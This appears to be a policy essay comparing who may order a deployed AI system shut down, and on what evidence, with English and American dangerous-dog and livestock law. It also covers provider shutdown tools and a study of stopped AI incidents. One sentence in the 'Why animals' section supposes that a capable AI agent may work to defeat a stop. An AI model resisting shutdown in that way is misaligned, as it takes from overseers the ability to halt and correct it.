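# Who May Order a Deployed AI System Shut Down, and on What Evidence: A Comparison with Dangerous-Dog and Livestock Law

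## What it means to order an AI system shut down, and why animal law is compared

An order to shut down an AI system is an instruction from a public authority that whoever runs the system must stop some or all of its use. Governments have only recently begun to issue such orders to the makers of large AI models, and few have settled who may issue them, how much proof is needed, or how a company can challenge them. Courts and officials have been deciding comparable cases about dogs and livestock for well over a century.

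The provider is the company that develops an AI model and makes it available. A deployer is a person or organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, that uses the system in its own work. In animal law, the keeper is the person legally responsible for an animal, whether or not they own it. The provider is the closest equivalent to a keeper for an AI model.

### What an order can stop

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the provider produces by training the model on text. Most users never have a copy. The provider keeps the file on servers in a data centre, either its own or a cloud company's. A user's request travels over the internet to one of those servers, which uses the weights to compute an answer (a step called inference) and sends it back. Other software along the route checks which account sent each request, counts requests, and screens questions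 and answers for dangerous content. So a provider can cut off one customer, or block one kind of answer, and leave everything else running.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways a provider can restrict or shut down a deployed AI model. The provider can block particular users, block everyone except an approved list, or cap the number of requests per hour. It can also remove a capability, for instance by filtering out anything that looks like malware or a viral genome, or forbid a whole use, such as driving cars. Shutdown, the last resort, can mean taking the model off the market, cutting the power or destroying the model's files. The paper recommends having the narrower tools available because a full shutdown can break products that other firms have built on the model, which in some industries could lead to deaths. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours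 and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before customers had built much on either, but orders to shut down today's models will rarely cause so little disruption.

A narrow order also works only if the provider can limit the shutdown to what the order covers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a US order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two of the company's models, and the company suspended access for every user because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), still a proposal, would require the largest providers to maintain separate working switches for a single account or pattern of use, all user access, inference, and the whole system.

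None of this works once the weights have been leaked or released, because anyone with a copy can run the model. O'Brien and colleagues called their own measures "largely unenforceable" for open-source models.

Agents raise a different problem. An agent is a model connected to a program that acts for it. For example, the model writes a request to send an email, and the program, often on another company's server, sends it. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) counts at least six places to halt such a system, from the model to the power supply, and a halt at any one of them is incomplete. If the model is stopped, instructions it has already issued may still go through. If the program's server is shut down, someone can restart the program elsewhere, and no halt reverses a payment the agent has already made.

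Stops also differ in how final they are. A suspension is temporary and leaves the model intact so that it can return. A withdrawal ends the model's availability to new users. A recall takes back or disables systems that users already have. Decommissioning retires the model permanently. Withdrawal and recall are very different for physical goods, since removing a faulty kettle from shops does nothing about the ones in people's kitchens. But users of a hosted model never receive the model itself, so the provider can achieve both by cutting off access. The difference matters mainly for copies of the model and for products that other firms have built with it.

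Providers already retire models routinely. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired and requests to it begin to fail, although Amazon and Google set their own dates on their cloud services. Claude Opus 3 was retired on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. But Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A stored model can be returned to service, so this kind of retirement is closer to a very long suspension than to a death.

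Deleting the weights is the real counterpart of destroying an animal, and the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered it. In 2021 the commission made Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent, along with the face data. Perez points out that such orders are hard to verify, because anyone can copy weights quickly and an outsider cannot readily confirm that the last copy is gone, and that the commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement.

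### Six questions, and how sure is sure enough

Six questions bring out how an order works, whether its object is a dog, a flock or a model.

1. Who gives the order? It could be a police officer, a court, a minister or an agency.
2. What is the trigger, meaning the fact that must exist before the authority may act, and what is the standard of proof, meaning how sure of that fact the authority must be?
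3. What happens in the meantime? Interim restraint means holding or limiting the animal or model before the final decision.
4. How can the keeper or provider contest the order, and can they get a stay, a court order that pauses enforcement while the challenge goes ahead?
5. What must the keeper or provider do, from fitting a muzzle to repairing a safeguard?
6. How does it end? The animal or model may return, return under conditions, or never return.

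A trigger can rest on a conduct rule, which concerns what a particular animal or model has done, or on a type rule, which concerns the class it belongs to. A rule about biting is a conduct rule, while a breed ban and a rule based on the amount of computing power used to train a model are both type rules.

Standards of proof form a ladder. These are the American rungs, each with an ordinary use.

| Standard | How sure the decision-maker must be | Example |
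| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable suspicion | Has specific reasons to suspect, though the suspicion may well be wrong | An officer stops someone in the street for brief questioning |
| Probable cause | Sees a fair chance, which need not be above even | A judge issues a warrant to search a house |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Thinks it more likely than not | A driver has to pay for a crash |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Thinks it highly probable | A court commits a person to a psychiatric hospital |
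| Beyond reasonable doubt | Has no reasonable doubt left | A jury convicts a defendant of murder |

English civil courts also use the middle standard, which they call the "balance of probabilities". It is the only standard with an agreed number, anything over 50%. In general, the more a mistake would harm the losing party, the higher the standard.

A standard of proof means little until one knows what the authority has to prove. It may be easy to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a dog bit a postman, but it is hard to prove to any standard that it will bite again. Likewise, an agency might show for certain that a model once wrote working attack code and still be guessing whether public access to the model makes a serious attack more likely. Some AI rules use wording that matches none of the usual standards. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to suspend use when they have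 "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk, which is probably close to the lowest standard.

The route for a challenge matters as much as the standard. Suppose an official orders the killing of a dog on one neighbour's word. In a fresh ("de novo") appeal, the court hears the neighbour, the keeper and any other witnesses, and decides for itself whether the dog bit anyone. In judicial review, the court mostly leaves the facts alone and considers whether the official had the power to give the order, followed a fair procedure and reached a decision that a reasonable official could have reached. A keeper who says the official has the wrong dog therefore wants a fresh appeal. Someone who was denied a hearing can win on judicial review, but the official usually then decides again and may reach the same decision. Disputes about AI models will often concern technical facts, such as whether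 a trick for getting round a model's safeguards gives attackers anything they lacked before. A provider that can get only judicial review may never have a court decide that kind of question.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported AI harms, for cases in which a system was stopped. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models judged whether AI was central to the harm, whether a stop would have been feasible, and what, if anything, stopped the system. Perez fixed these questions before the coding began. He fixed and registered his rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the whole set, but after both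 models had finished and he had seen their disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents.

AI played only an incidental part in 187 incidents, which left 1,213. In 972 of those, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A company that withdraws its product after the harm is over does not count as stopping it. For example, a security robot that ran into a small child in a Silicon Valley mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol counts as unstopped, even though the mall docked its robots within days. Of the 241 systems that were stopped, 76 were stopped by private decisions, such as a company withdrawing its own product, 58 by agency and executive orders, 41 by court orders, 34 by platforms or cloud companies cutting them off, and 32 by built-in technical switches. Public authorities therefore stopped the system in about one in twelve of the 1,213 incidents.

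Perez then sorted the 972 unstopped cases by what was missing. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a way to stop the system could have existed but did not. He attributes 506 of these to a lack of legal or institutional authority and 126 to a lack of technology. His typical example of the legal gap is COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Critics documented its errors and defendants challenged it in court, but the courts did not halt it, and no other body had been set up to do so.

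That second 80% (506 of 632) deserves more suspicion than the first. Perez's rules define harms from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms, mainly deepfakes, as legal gaps, and both models cited that convention in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 were counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall to about 41%. This test is harsher than the ones Perez reports, in which the share stays at 68% or above, and it probably goes too far, because a missing duty to take down deepfakes is a gap in the law. Still, it shows that the result depends heavily on one convention. The result also reverses for physical harms (13 legal gaps to 51 technical ones) and for agents (5 to 30). These numbers are small and Perez calls the breakdown exploratory, but these categories cover the systems most like a loose dog.

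Perez acknowledges the other weaknesses. The database holds only reported harms, and stops that work quietly seldom make the news, so the 80% figure should not be read as the rate for AI in general. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez picked 24 hard cases on which the models had agreed, rechecked them, and changed five. However, where the models disagreed and no other rule settled the matter, he resolved the case against his own thesis.

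His survey of the law is simpler and bears more directly on who may order a shutdown. He examined forty instruments that govern AI, from statutes to technical standards and company policies, and found binding provisions on stopping an AI system in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. The total of forty makes such provisions look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the instruments are American state statutes on companion chatbots that closely resemble one another, and counting those as one gives seven out of 28. Several others are voluntary, so they could not bind anyone.

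The seven are limited, though. California's provision concerns licensees who modify a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Only the EU's act, one of the Korean acts and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation, and the EU's act leaves that step to the deployer and the human overseer. None of the forty specifies who may let a system return to service, or on what evidence.

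No American instrument on the list gives a public authority power to halt a running AI system, and the June 2026 order has drawn attention to this gap. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask what standards determine whether a model is a national-security risk and which legal powers the government means to use. These are roughly the first two of the six questions. The same month, Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, called on Congress to settle who has the power to order a shutdown.

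### Why animals

Perez takes his main precedents from escalators, chemical plants and railways, but he notes a limit: a train resists its brakes only through momentum, while a capable agent may work to defeat the stop. The older law he describes deals with people, who resist strategically, and machines, which are inert. Animals fit neither description, yet legal systems have had to stop them too. A dog acts on its own, its keeper cannot fully predict it, and it cannot answer for itself in court, so the order goes to the keeper. Officials may have to decide quickly, on thin evidence, about an animal that could be harmless, and killing it is irreversible. Legislatures and courts have answered all six questions, both for single dogs that have bitten someone and for whole herds that may carry a disease. Legal scholars have compared robots with animals before, often to decide who pays for damage,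 but nobody seems to have published work applying dangerous-dog procedure to AI shutdown orders. Any lesson for AI is therefore an inference from two separate bodies of law, and each feature needs its own argument.

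## English law on dangerous dogs and dogs that attack livestock

An English court can order a dog restrained or killed under any of three rules. An act of 1871 lets anyone bring a civil complaint about a dangerous dog. The *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* added a criminal offence covering dogs that are dangerously out of control and a ban on certain types of dog. The complaint and the offence depend on the dog's conduct, while the ban depends on its type. A farmer sometimes needs no court order to kill a dog that is attacking livestock. Wales has the same rules, and Scotland shares some of them.

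### A civil complaint about a dangerous dog

The main provision of the *Dogs Act 1871*, section 2, allows a magistrates' court, which handles less serious crimes and some civil matters, to hear a complaint that a dog is "dangerous, and not kept under proper control". If the magistrates find the dog dangerous, they may order its owner to keep it under proper control, or they may order its destruction.

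A complaint can be very short. In *Shufflebottom v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester*, which concerned a dog called Trigger, the complaint alleged that at 5pm on 30 December 2001, in the Scottish town of Kirkcudbright, Neil Shufflebottom owned a dangerous dog that was not under proper control. It called on him to show why the magistrates should not make an order.

A case under the Dogs Act 1871 is civil, so the complainant has to prove it only on the balance of probabilities, and the owner is not convicted of an offence. The campaign group Deed Not Breed explains in *Dogs Act 1871* that the police or the council usually bring the complaint, but a private individual can too. The incident may have happened anywhere, including the owner's home. A court will rarely find a dog dangerous because of a single incident unless that incident was exceptional.

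The *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* clarified that magistrates can make an order under the old act whether or not the dog has injured anyone. They can specify measures such as a muzzle, a lead or a ban from certain places, and can require the owner to neuter a male dog if that would make it less dangerous. The oldest route is therefore also the most flexible, but the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Dangerous Dog Offences*, tells prosecutors that a criminal charge will usually be more suitable if the evidence supports one. The police may still pursue a complaint alongside the charge.

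### The offence of a dog dangerously out of control

If a dog of any breed is "dangerously out of control" anywhere in England or Wales, its owner and whoever is in charge of it at the time both commit an offence under section 3 of the 1991 Act. A dog meets this definition whenever there are grounds for "reasonable apprehension" that it will injure someone, whether or not it does. Its keeper can therefore be prosecuted if it corners a jogger and snarls but doesn't bite. The offence is aggravated if the dog injures a person or an assistance dog. The maximum prison sentence is six months for the basic offence, five years if a person is injured and 14 years if the person dies.

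The prosecution must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, but it need not prove that the keeper was careless. According to the CPS, a keeper who had no reason to expect the dog to behave that way is still guilty. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025) discusses a limit on this liability, which is that the keeper must have done, or failed to do, something that contributed to what happened. In the leading case, Robinson-Pierre, police officers had broken into a house, and the dog got out and attacked them. The Court of Appeal held that a keeper is not liable when somebody else's act is the whole cause. Keepers also have a defence when the dog threatens a trespasser in their home, but in 2021 the High Court refused to treat a postal worker as a trespasser for putting fingers through the letterbox.

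Once the offence is proved, what happens to the dog depends on a second test, whether the dog "would not constitute a danger to public safety", and on who has to satisfy the court of this.

| How the case reached court | Starting point | What saves the dog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint under the 1871 Act | Magistrates choose between control and destruction | They choose control |
| Conviction under section 3, no injury | The dog lives | The court sees no need to destroy it |
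| Conviction under section 3, with injury | The court must order destruction | The keeper satisfies the court that the dog would not be a danger |
| Conviction for keeping a banned type | The court must order destruction | The keeper satisfies the court on danger, then obtains an exemption |
| Banned type, but no prosecution | The court must order destruction | The same two steps |

An injury moves the burden of proof from the prosecution to the keeper. The Court of Appeal said this in Kelleher (2012), which the CPS guidance quotes. When a court decides whether a dog would be a danger, the 1991 Act requires it to consider the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and whether the dog's owner or the person in charge of it is "a fit and proper person" to have charge of it. The court may also consider anything else relevant.

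Judges have read "fit and proper" as a practical test. In *Dodsworth & Graham-Burrows v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2019), the High Court adopted an earlier ruling that the test covers whether the person is willing to control the dog, would notice when it needed controlling, and could physically control it. A person of good character might fail because of poor health or too many other responsibilities.

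Courts also have a middle option, the contingent destruction order, which lets the dog live on condition that its keeper controls it. The 1991 Act allows the court to name the same control measures as in a civil complaint. In section 3 cases, a court should ordinarily consider this order before ordering immediate destruction. The section that creates these orders gives no procedure for deciding whether a keeper has broken one. Magistrates in Liverpool refused a police application to enforce such an order against Eddie, a Staffordshire bull terrier cross that had injured a man in 2016. The police took the dispute about the court's powers to the High Court.

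Under the act, nobody may kill the dog until the time for appealing has expired and any appeal has ended, so the keeper gets a stay without asking for one. The Crown Court hears appeals from magistrates afresh. On a further appeal, the High Court considers only whether the Crown Court made an error of law, and in Dodsworth it said it would be slow to disturb a finding about danger or fitness.

### The ban on types

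In May 1991 a pit bull terrier savaged a six-year-old girl. Amid public outcry, the House of Commons passed the Dangerous Dogs Bill in a single day. Section 1 of the act banned the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa, and ministers added the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro the same year. Since 31 December 2023 it has also been illegal in England and Wales to breed, sell or give away an XL Bully, a large and heavily muscled dog, or to take one out in public without a muzzle and lead. Since 1 February 2024 it has been illegal to have one without an exemption. In June 2026 the government also banned leaving children under 12 alone with such dogs, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Bans Children Under 12 From Being Alone With 'Dangerous' Dogs* (2026).

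The act makes it easier for a minister to ban a type of dog than to require muzzles and leads for it. A minister can ban any type that appears to have been bred for fighting, or to have the characteristics of a type that was. The act does not require the minister to find that the dogs are dangerous or to consult anyone, and the order stands unless either House of Parliament votes to annul it. Under section 2, a minister can require muzzles and leads for a type that presents "a serious danger to the public", but must first consult people with relevant knowledge, including welfare, veterinary and breed organisations, and both Houses must approve the order.

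A type is wider than a breed. In Dunne and Brock, two cases heard together in 1993, the High Court ruled that section 1 covers any dog with a substantial number of the physical characteristics of the banned breed. The trial court must decide this as a matter of fact. A crossbreed can therefore be a banned dog, and pedigree papers do not settle the matter. According to The Independent's law report, the High Court also corrected a judge who had treated behaviour as irrelevant to whether Karen Brock's dog Buster was a pit bull.

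If the prosecution alleges that a dog is a banned type, section 5 of the act requires the court to presume that it is unless the keeper proves otherwise. The keeper must give at least 14 days' notice of the evidence. In practice, the prosecution relies on a report by a Dog Legislation Officer, a specially trained police officer, and a keeper who disagrees has to hire an expert. The allegation still needs some basis, since prosecutors have to assess the officer's report as they would any other expert evidence. But the keeper bears the risk in a borderline case, and may then also have to satisfy the court that the dog is not a danger to public safety.

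A keeper who persuades the court that a banned dog is not a danger to the public can have it exempted. The court makes a contingent destruction order, under which the dog will be destroyed unless the keeper meets the conditions of an exemption scheme, revised in 2015, within two months. The court can extend that deadline. The keeper must have the dog neutered and microchipped, take out third-party insurance and obtain a certificate. For the rest of its life, the dog must be muzzled and on a lead in public. The CPS reads the law as requiring the muzzle even inside a car, if the car is in a public place. The keeper must house the dog securely, and it must live at the keeper's address for all but 30 days a year. The environment department, Defra, keeps a register of exempted dogs. XL Bullies have a separate scheme with similar terms.

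The Dodsworth judgment shows how much then depends on the keeper. Oscar, a pit bull type, had an exemption from 2013, but his insurance lapsed in April 2014. When an officer called in June 2016, Damian Dodsworth said that Oscar was living with his former partner and that the insurance was not his problem. Police seized Oscar in March 2017, and magistrates ordered his destruction that May. The judgment also covers Hayden Graham-Burrows's dog Blue, whom police had seized with a second dog, China, from a house with rubbish and excrement in the garden. Officers had found China aggressive and impossible to handle, but an expert who later examined both dogs handled her all over and saw no sign of fear or aggression. The Crown Court upheld the destruction of both dogs in October 2017 because it did not consider their owner a fit and proper person, citing the state of the garden, his record and his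 failure to produce a lead.

Courts cannot send such a dog to a new home with somebody more reliable, because they have ruled that they can consider only people who already have some history of looking after it. When police have seized a banned dog without prosecuting anyone, the court must be satisfied that the dog would not be a danger before it can consider the conditions of a contingent order. It cannot choose that order merely because the conditions would protect the public.

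The type rule mostly determines which dogs come before a court and who bears the burden of proof. The court then decides whether a dog should live based on how the dog and its keeper have behaved.

### Seizure and the wait for a decision

A police constable or an authorised council officer may seize a dog in a public place if it "appears to him" to be a banned type or dangerously out of control. This threshold is well below what a court needs for a destruction order. On private property they may seize a dog that appears dangerously out of control, and a magistrate who has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed an offence under the act can issue a search warrant. Section 5 puts no limit on how long the police can then keep the dog. Since 2015, if the police consider a suspected banned dog safe, they have been able to send it home under conditions until a court decides.

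Many dogs nevertheless stay in kennels. In *Stronge v The Commissioner of Police*, both sides accepted that Bleu, a pit bull type, had an excellent temperament and no known history of aggression, but he was kept in a contractor's kennels while his owner appealed against a destruction order. These cases can take years. Magistrates ordered the destruction of a pit bull called Lightning in May 2021, and the Court of Appeal was hearing a challenge over the dog in January 2024. Another dog, China, was in police custody when a vet found a tumour that had spread and put her down, before her owner's case reached the High Court.

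The XL Bully ban multiplied seizures of suspected banned dogs. Police seized 4,586 between February and September 2024, according to The Independent, and each cost about £1,000 a month to keep. The newspaper also reported figures from 19 forces, which seized 1,991 suspected banned dogs in the first eight months of 2024, compared with 283 in 2023. In those eight months, 818 dogs were destroyed, but some of them may have been seized in 2023, so the figures do not show what share of seized dogs were destroyed.

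The National Police Chiefs' Council, in *500% increase in police costs for dealing with dangerous dogs*, put kennel and vet bills at £4 million in 2018 and forecast up to £25 million for the year to April 2025. At £1,000 a month per dog, £25 million would keep about 2,000 dogs in kennels for a year. In North Wales the average stay rose from 22 days in 2020 to 128 in 2023, then fell to 76 in 2025. The daily cost per dog there almost doubled between 2022 and 2025, to £23.83. British Transport Police reported 19 seizures between February 2024 and December 2025, with 14 dogs in kennels. The College of Policing's *Dog kennelling demand reduction programme* now aims to shorten stays and manage more suitable dogs outside kennels.

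The act lets a court order an offender to pay for keeping the dog until it is destroyed. In a case reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database, an owner named Bates had to pay £8.81 a day from July 1994 while he pursued his appeals. The automatic stay keeps the dog alive during an appeal, but the keeper may face a growing bill and go years without the dog.

### Dempsey

The best-known case under the act began in April 1992, when a friend of Dianne Fanneran took Fanneran's pit bull terrier, Dempsey, for a walk in London. Dempsey was on a lead and muzzled, as the law required. The dog seemed unwell, and the friend took the muzzle off. The defence said this was to let Dempsey vomit. Two passing police officers saw Dempsey without the muzzle, and three months later magistrates in Ealing ordered that the dog be destroyed.

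*Love Dempsey, hate pit-bulls* (The Independent, 1995) explained that the act at that time required courts to order a dog destroyed after a conviction, however brief the lapse and however gentle the dog. Dempsey's case went on appeal to the Crown Court, the High Court and the House of Lords, while newspapers followed the story and Brigitte Bardot offered the dog a home. *When the law has gone to the dogs*, a column in the South China Morning Post, put the cost to the British taxpayer at HK$720,000, roughly £60,000 at the time.

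On 22 November 1995, the High Court quashed the destruction order against Fanneran's dog on procedural grounds, because nobody had told Fanneran about the hearing at which the magistrates made it. The judges did so even though destruction was compulsory and she could hardly have changed the result by attending. Animal People's *Court Calendar* (1995) reported that one of them, Mr Justice Rougier, wrote that the act "bears all the hallmarks of an ill-thought-out piece of legislation". The High Court had already quashed another destruction order for a similar reason, in a case that Lexploria also records. Magistrates had ordered the killing of a man's dog in March 1992 without giving him notice or a chance to speak.

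Dempsey went home and lived to about 17. A campaigner wrote in The Independent's *Victim of a dogmatic law* that Dempsey had spent almost four years in police kennels, and that owners in such cases were not allowed to see their dogs. The dates suggest a little over three and a half years, or about a fifth of her life.

In 1997 Parliament gave magistrates the discretion, which the Ealing magistrates had lacked, to spare a dog like Dempsey if they are satisfied that she would not be a danger. Her case is a good argument for that change. Because the earlier rule had no exceptions, the courts spent three years on procedural questions about muzzles and notices, and none of them had the power to spare a dog simply because she was harmless.

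### Whether type rules work

The argument for a type rule is that officials can act before a dog's first attack, which may be fatal if the dog is very powerful. The Independent's 1995 editorial, although sympathetic to Dempsey, made this case, saying that hundreds of pit bulls had been muzzled under the act, that compulsory neutering had reduced their numbers, and that the law had "almost certainly saved lives". Under a type rule, officials also do not need to predict how each dog will behave, at least at first.

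In a joint position paper (2021), the British Veterinary Association and the British Small Animal Veterinary Association called for the repeal of section 1 and a "deed-not-breed" approach. They argued that aggression has many causes, including how people treat and train their dogs. Cases like that of Bleu, who lost his liberty because of how he looked, support their position. So does the history of the XL Bully, a powerful type that was not on the 1991 list. It became popular, and ministers banned it only after a series of deaths.

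The figures on bites do not settle whether the ban worked. Tulloch and colleagues, in a 2021 study in *Scientific Reports*, found that the rate of admissions to English hospitals for dog bites rose from 6.34 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 14.99 in 2018, driven by a tripling among adults. Critics of the ban can fairly conclude that it did not bring bites down overall. But the series starts seven years after the act, so it has no earlier figures for comparison, and it counts bites by every kind of dog, of which the banned types were a small minority. The ban could have prevented some of the worst attacks without visibly changing the overall rate.

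The police chiefs claim that the XL Bully ban has "undoubtedly" driven down attacks. They may be right, but they enforce the ban, and any fall in attacks since it began could have other causes. The type rule's drawbacks are much easier to see than its benefits. It has led to thousands of seizures and tens of millions of pounds in spending, much of it on holding dogs that had not hurt anyone.

### Dogs that attack livestock

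The offence in section 3 of the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 can cover attacks on animals as well as people. The CPS advises that a dog attacking a sheep or an alpaca may count as dangerously out of control, partly because the animal's owner could get hurt trying to stop it. Under the Dogs Act 1906, injuring cattle or poultry or chasing livestock can also help to show that a dog is dangerous. Under the Dogs (Protection of Livestock) Act 1953, it is an offence, punishable only by a fine, if a dog worries livestock on farmland. Worrying includes chasing as well as biting.

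None of this helps a farmer who has just found a dog among the sheep. Section 9 of the Animals Act 1971 gives someone who has killed or injured a dog a defence if the dog's owner sues, but that person has to prove every part of it. The law is therefore narrower than Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Dangerous and banned dogs* suggests, which says simply that a farmer may shoot a dog that is worrying livestock.

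To rely on the defence, a person must own or possess the livestock, occupy the land it is on, or be acting with the authority of someone who does. The dog must also have been worrying the livestock or about to, with no other reasonable way to stop it. If the attack is over, the dog must instead still be nearby and under nobody's control, with no practicable way of finding out whose it is. A farmer who recognises a neighbour's dog after the attack therefore cannot rely on the defence. A reasonable belief that one of these situations existed is enough, even if it is mistaken. The defence is not available if the livestock had strayed onto land where the dog was entitled to be. The farmer must also notify the police within 48 hours.

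This is the only part of English dog law that lets a private person decide to kill a dog, and it does so only in an emergency. No official approves the killing beforehand, but the duty to notify puts it on record while the evidence is fresh. A farmer who doesn't report the killing loses the defence, even if the emergency was real. The defence covers only civil claims, so a farmer who shot a dog needlessly could also be prosecuted.

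More often the farmer finds dead sheep but no dog, and it is hard to prove which dog killed them. The Dogs (Protection of Livestock) (Amendment) Act 2025 gives the police new powers for these cases. They can seize and detain a dog that they reasonably believe has attacked or worried livestock and may do so again, and with a warrant they can search premises for evidence. They can also take samples from the dog and the livestock, so that a laboratory can compare DNA from a wound with a swab from the dog's mouth. The Act also removes the cap on the fine, extends the offence to roads and paths, and adds llamas and alpacas to the protected animals.

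## Dangerous-dog hearings in the United States

Many American states decide whether a dog is dangerous in a hearing separate from any prosecution of its keeper. The standard of proof varies by state. California requires a preponderance of the evidence, New York and Ohio require clear and convincing evidence, and Virginia requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Several states also classify dogs by how dangerous they are. California distinguishes "potentially dangerous" dogs from "vicious" ones, Virginia distinguishes "dangerous" from "vicious", and Ohio adds a milder "nuisance" category. A dog in a lower category usually goes home under restrictions, while one in the highest may be put down.

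### Three standards of proof

Under *Potentially Dangerous and Vicious Dogs* (1989), part of the California Food and Agricultural Code, an animal control or police officer must first have probable cause to believe that a dog is potentially dangerous or vicious. The head of the officer's agency then petitions the superior court, or a local hearing body if the city or county has created one. The court decides without a jury, "upon a preponderance of the evidence". Either side may appeal within five days, and a different judge then hears the evidence again from the beginning.

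A dog is potentially dangerous if it has given someone a minor bite without provocation. It is also potentially dangerous if, twice in three years, it has injured another animal or forced someone to defend themselves while off its keeper's property. The keeper must license and vaccinate the dog, keep it indoors or in a secure yard, and walk it on a leash. The dog is removed from the list of potentially dangerous dogs after three years without another incident, and the department can remove it sooner if training has reduced the risk. A dog is vicious if it has killed or severely injured someone without provocation, or if it was already listed as potentially dangerous and either repeats such behavior or has a keeper who breaks the rules. The department may kill a vicious dog only after a finding that its release "would create a significant threat to the public health, safety, and welfare".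 Otherwise the court must impose conditions on keeping it.

In New York, anyone who saw an attack or a threatened attack can swear a complaint before a local judge. New York's Agriculture and Markets Law, in *Dangerous dogs* (2024), requires whoever brings the case to prove it "by clear and convincing evidence". The standard was lower in 2002, when the court in *City of Hornell v. Harrison* applied a preponderance of the evidence. A judge who finds the dog dangerous must order neutering and a microchip, plus at least one further measure, such as training, a muzzle in public or insurance. The judge can order death or permanent confinement only if the dog, without justification, seriously injured or killed a person, or did the same to an animal within two years of hurting another animal.

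Ohio uses the same standard in a law that took effect on 20 March 2026. *Vicious, dangerous, and nuisance dog designation procedures* (2026), in the Ohio Revised Code, lets a dog warden with probable cause label a dog without first going to court if the dog is safe at home and has not killed or seriously injured anyone. The keeper has ten days to request a hearing. A warden who holds the dog must petition the court. In either case, the side that wants the label must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the dog committed the act. *Vicious, dangerous, and nuisance dog acts* (2026) classifies chasing a person in a menacing way as a nuisance act, injuring someone as a dangerous act, and killing or seriously injuring someone as a vicious act. The court may order the death of a dangerous or vicious dog, and must do so if the dog killed a person or caused certain grave injuries, such as serious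 permanent disfigurement.

Virginia treats the case much like a minor criminal charge. Under *Dangerous dogs; investigation, summons, and hearing*, in the Code of Virginia, an officer with "reason to believe" that a dog is dangerous applies for a summons against its keeper. The state must then "prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt", and juries are available on the same terms as in criminal cases. A dangerous dog is one that has seriously injured a person, or has killed or seriously injured a cat or another dog. It is allowed to live, under restrictions. A separate section, *Vicious dogs; penalties*, applies the same standard of proof to a dog that has killed or seriously injured a person, or that has repeated the behaviour that led a court to find it dangerous. If the court finds the dog vicious, it must order the dog killed.

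Virginia's requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt protects a keeper who says the officer has the wrong dog much more than one who admits the bite. Suppose a dog with no history bites a cyclist in front of several witnesses, and the wound needs thirty stitches. The witnesses can easily prove the bite, and once a Virginia court finds the dog vicious, it cannot spare it. The dog might well be safer in California, where the court needs less proof of the bite but must also find that releasing the dog would be a significant threat before ordering it destroyed.

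Virginia's dangerous-dog and vicious-dog categories also overlap, because both cover a dog that has seriously injured a person. In a dangerous-dog case, the court can decide on all the evidence that the dog is no threat to the community. It can also defer its finding, set conditions and dismiss the case if the keeper meets them, which resembles an English contingent destruction order. The vicious-dog section offers neither option. The officer's choice of section may therefore affect the outcome more than the standard of proof does.

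All four statutes classify dogs by their conduct. Virginia forbids a finding based solely on breed, and California bars local programmes for dangerous dogs from singling out breeds, with an exception in its health code. Ohio's definition of a vicious dog included pit bulls until the General Assembly removed them in an act that took effect in 2012.

### California's attempts at reform

California's state procedure is largely optional, because a city or county may adopt all of it, part of it or none. According to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Potentially Dangerous and Vicious Dogs* (2026), local hearing officers range from retired police officers to law students, the state does not require them to have legal training, and keepers rarely bring a lawyer. A court reviewing a hearing decision does not always decide the case afresh. In a tentative ruling on one vicious-dog decision,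 Judge Beckloff (2023) wrote that the court would review it only for substantial evidence. Under that test, the decision stands if the evidence, read in the agency's favour, could reasonably support it.

The city of Burbank ordered the death of Conan, a family dog that had bitten a neighbour. It inferred from the injury that nobody had provoked him, and found him vicious. On a fresh appeal, the superior court spared him because it doubted that inference and found that training and other conditions could reduce the risk enough. *Potentially dangerous and vicious dogs* (2025), from the California Senate Judiciary Committee, quotes this account from Social Compassion in Legislation, an advocacy group. The group adds that Conan was popular on social media and that his family raised money for the appeal, which most keepers could not do.

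The group sponsored a 2025 bill, AB 793, that would have required clear and convincing evidence to find a dog vicious or order its death. Animal shelters opposed the bill over its definition of provocation and its requirement for detailed written findings, but the Senate committee noted that they had no concerns about the higher standard of proof. A committee shelved the bill that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB793* (2025).

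A narrower bill, AB 2574, followed in 2026. It would have required every city and county to use the state's procedure and let keepers request a jury at the first hearing in superior court. The court's appellate division would have heard appeals afresh, without a jury, and would have had to admit all relevant evidence, which current law only permits. The bill would also have ended the rule that this appeal is final. An earlier version allowed a second jury on appeal and required clear and convincing evidence there. The Assembly Judiciary Committee removed both provisions, remarking that even human defendants do not get two jury trials, so the standard would have remained preponderance of the evidence at both the first hearing and the appeal.

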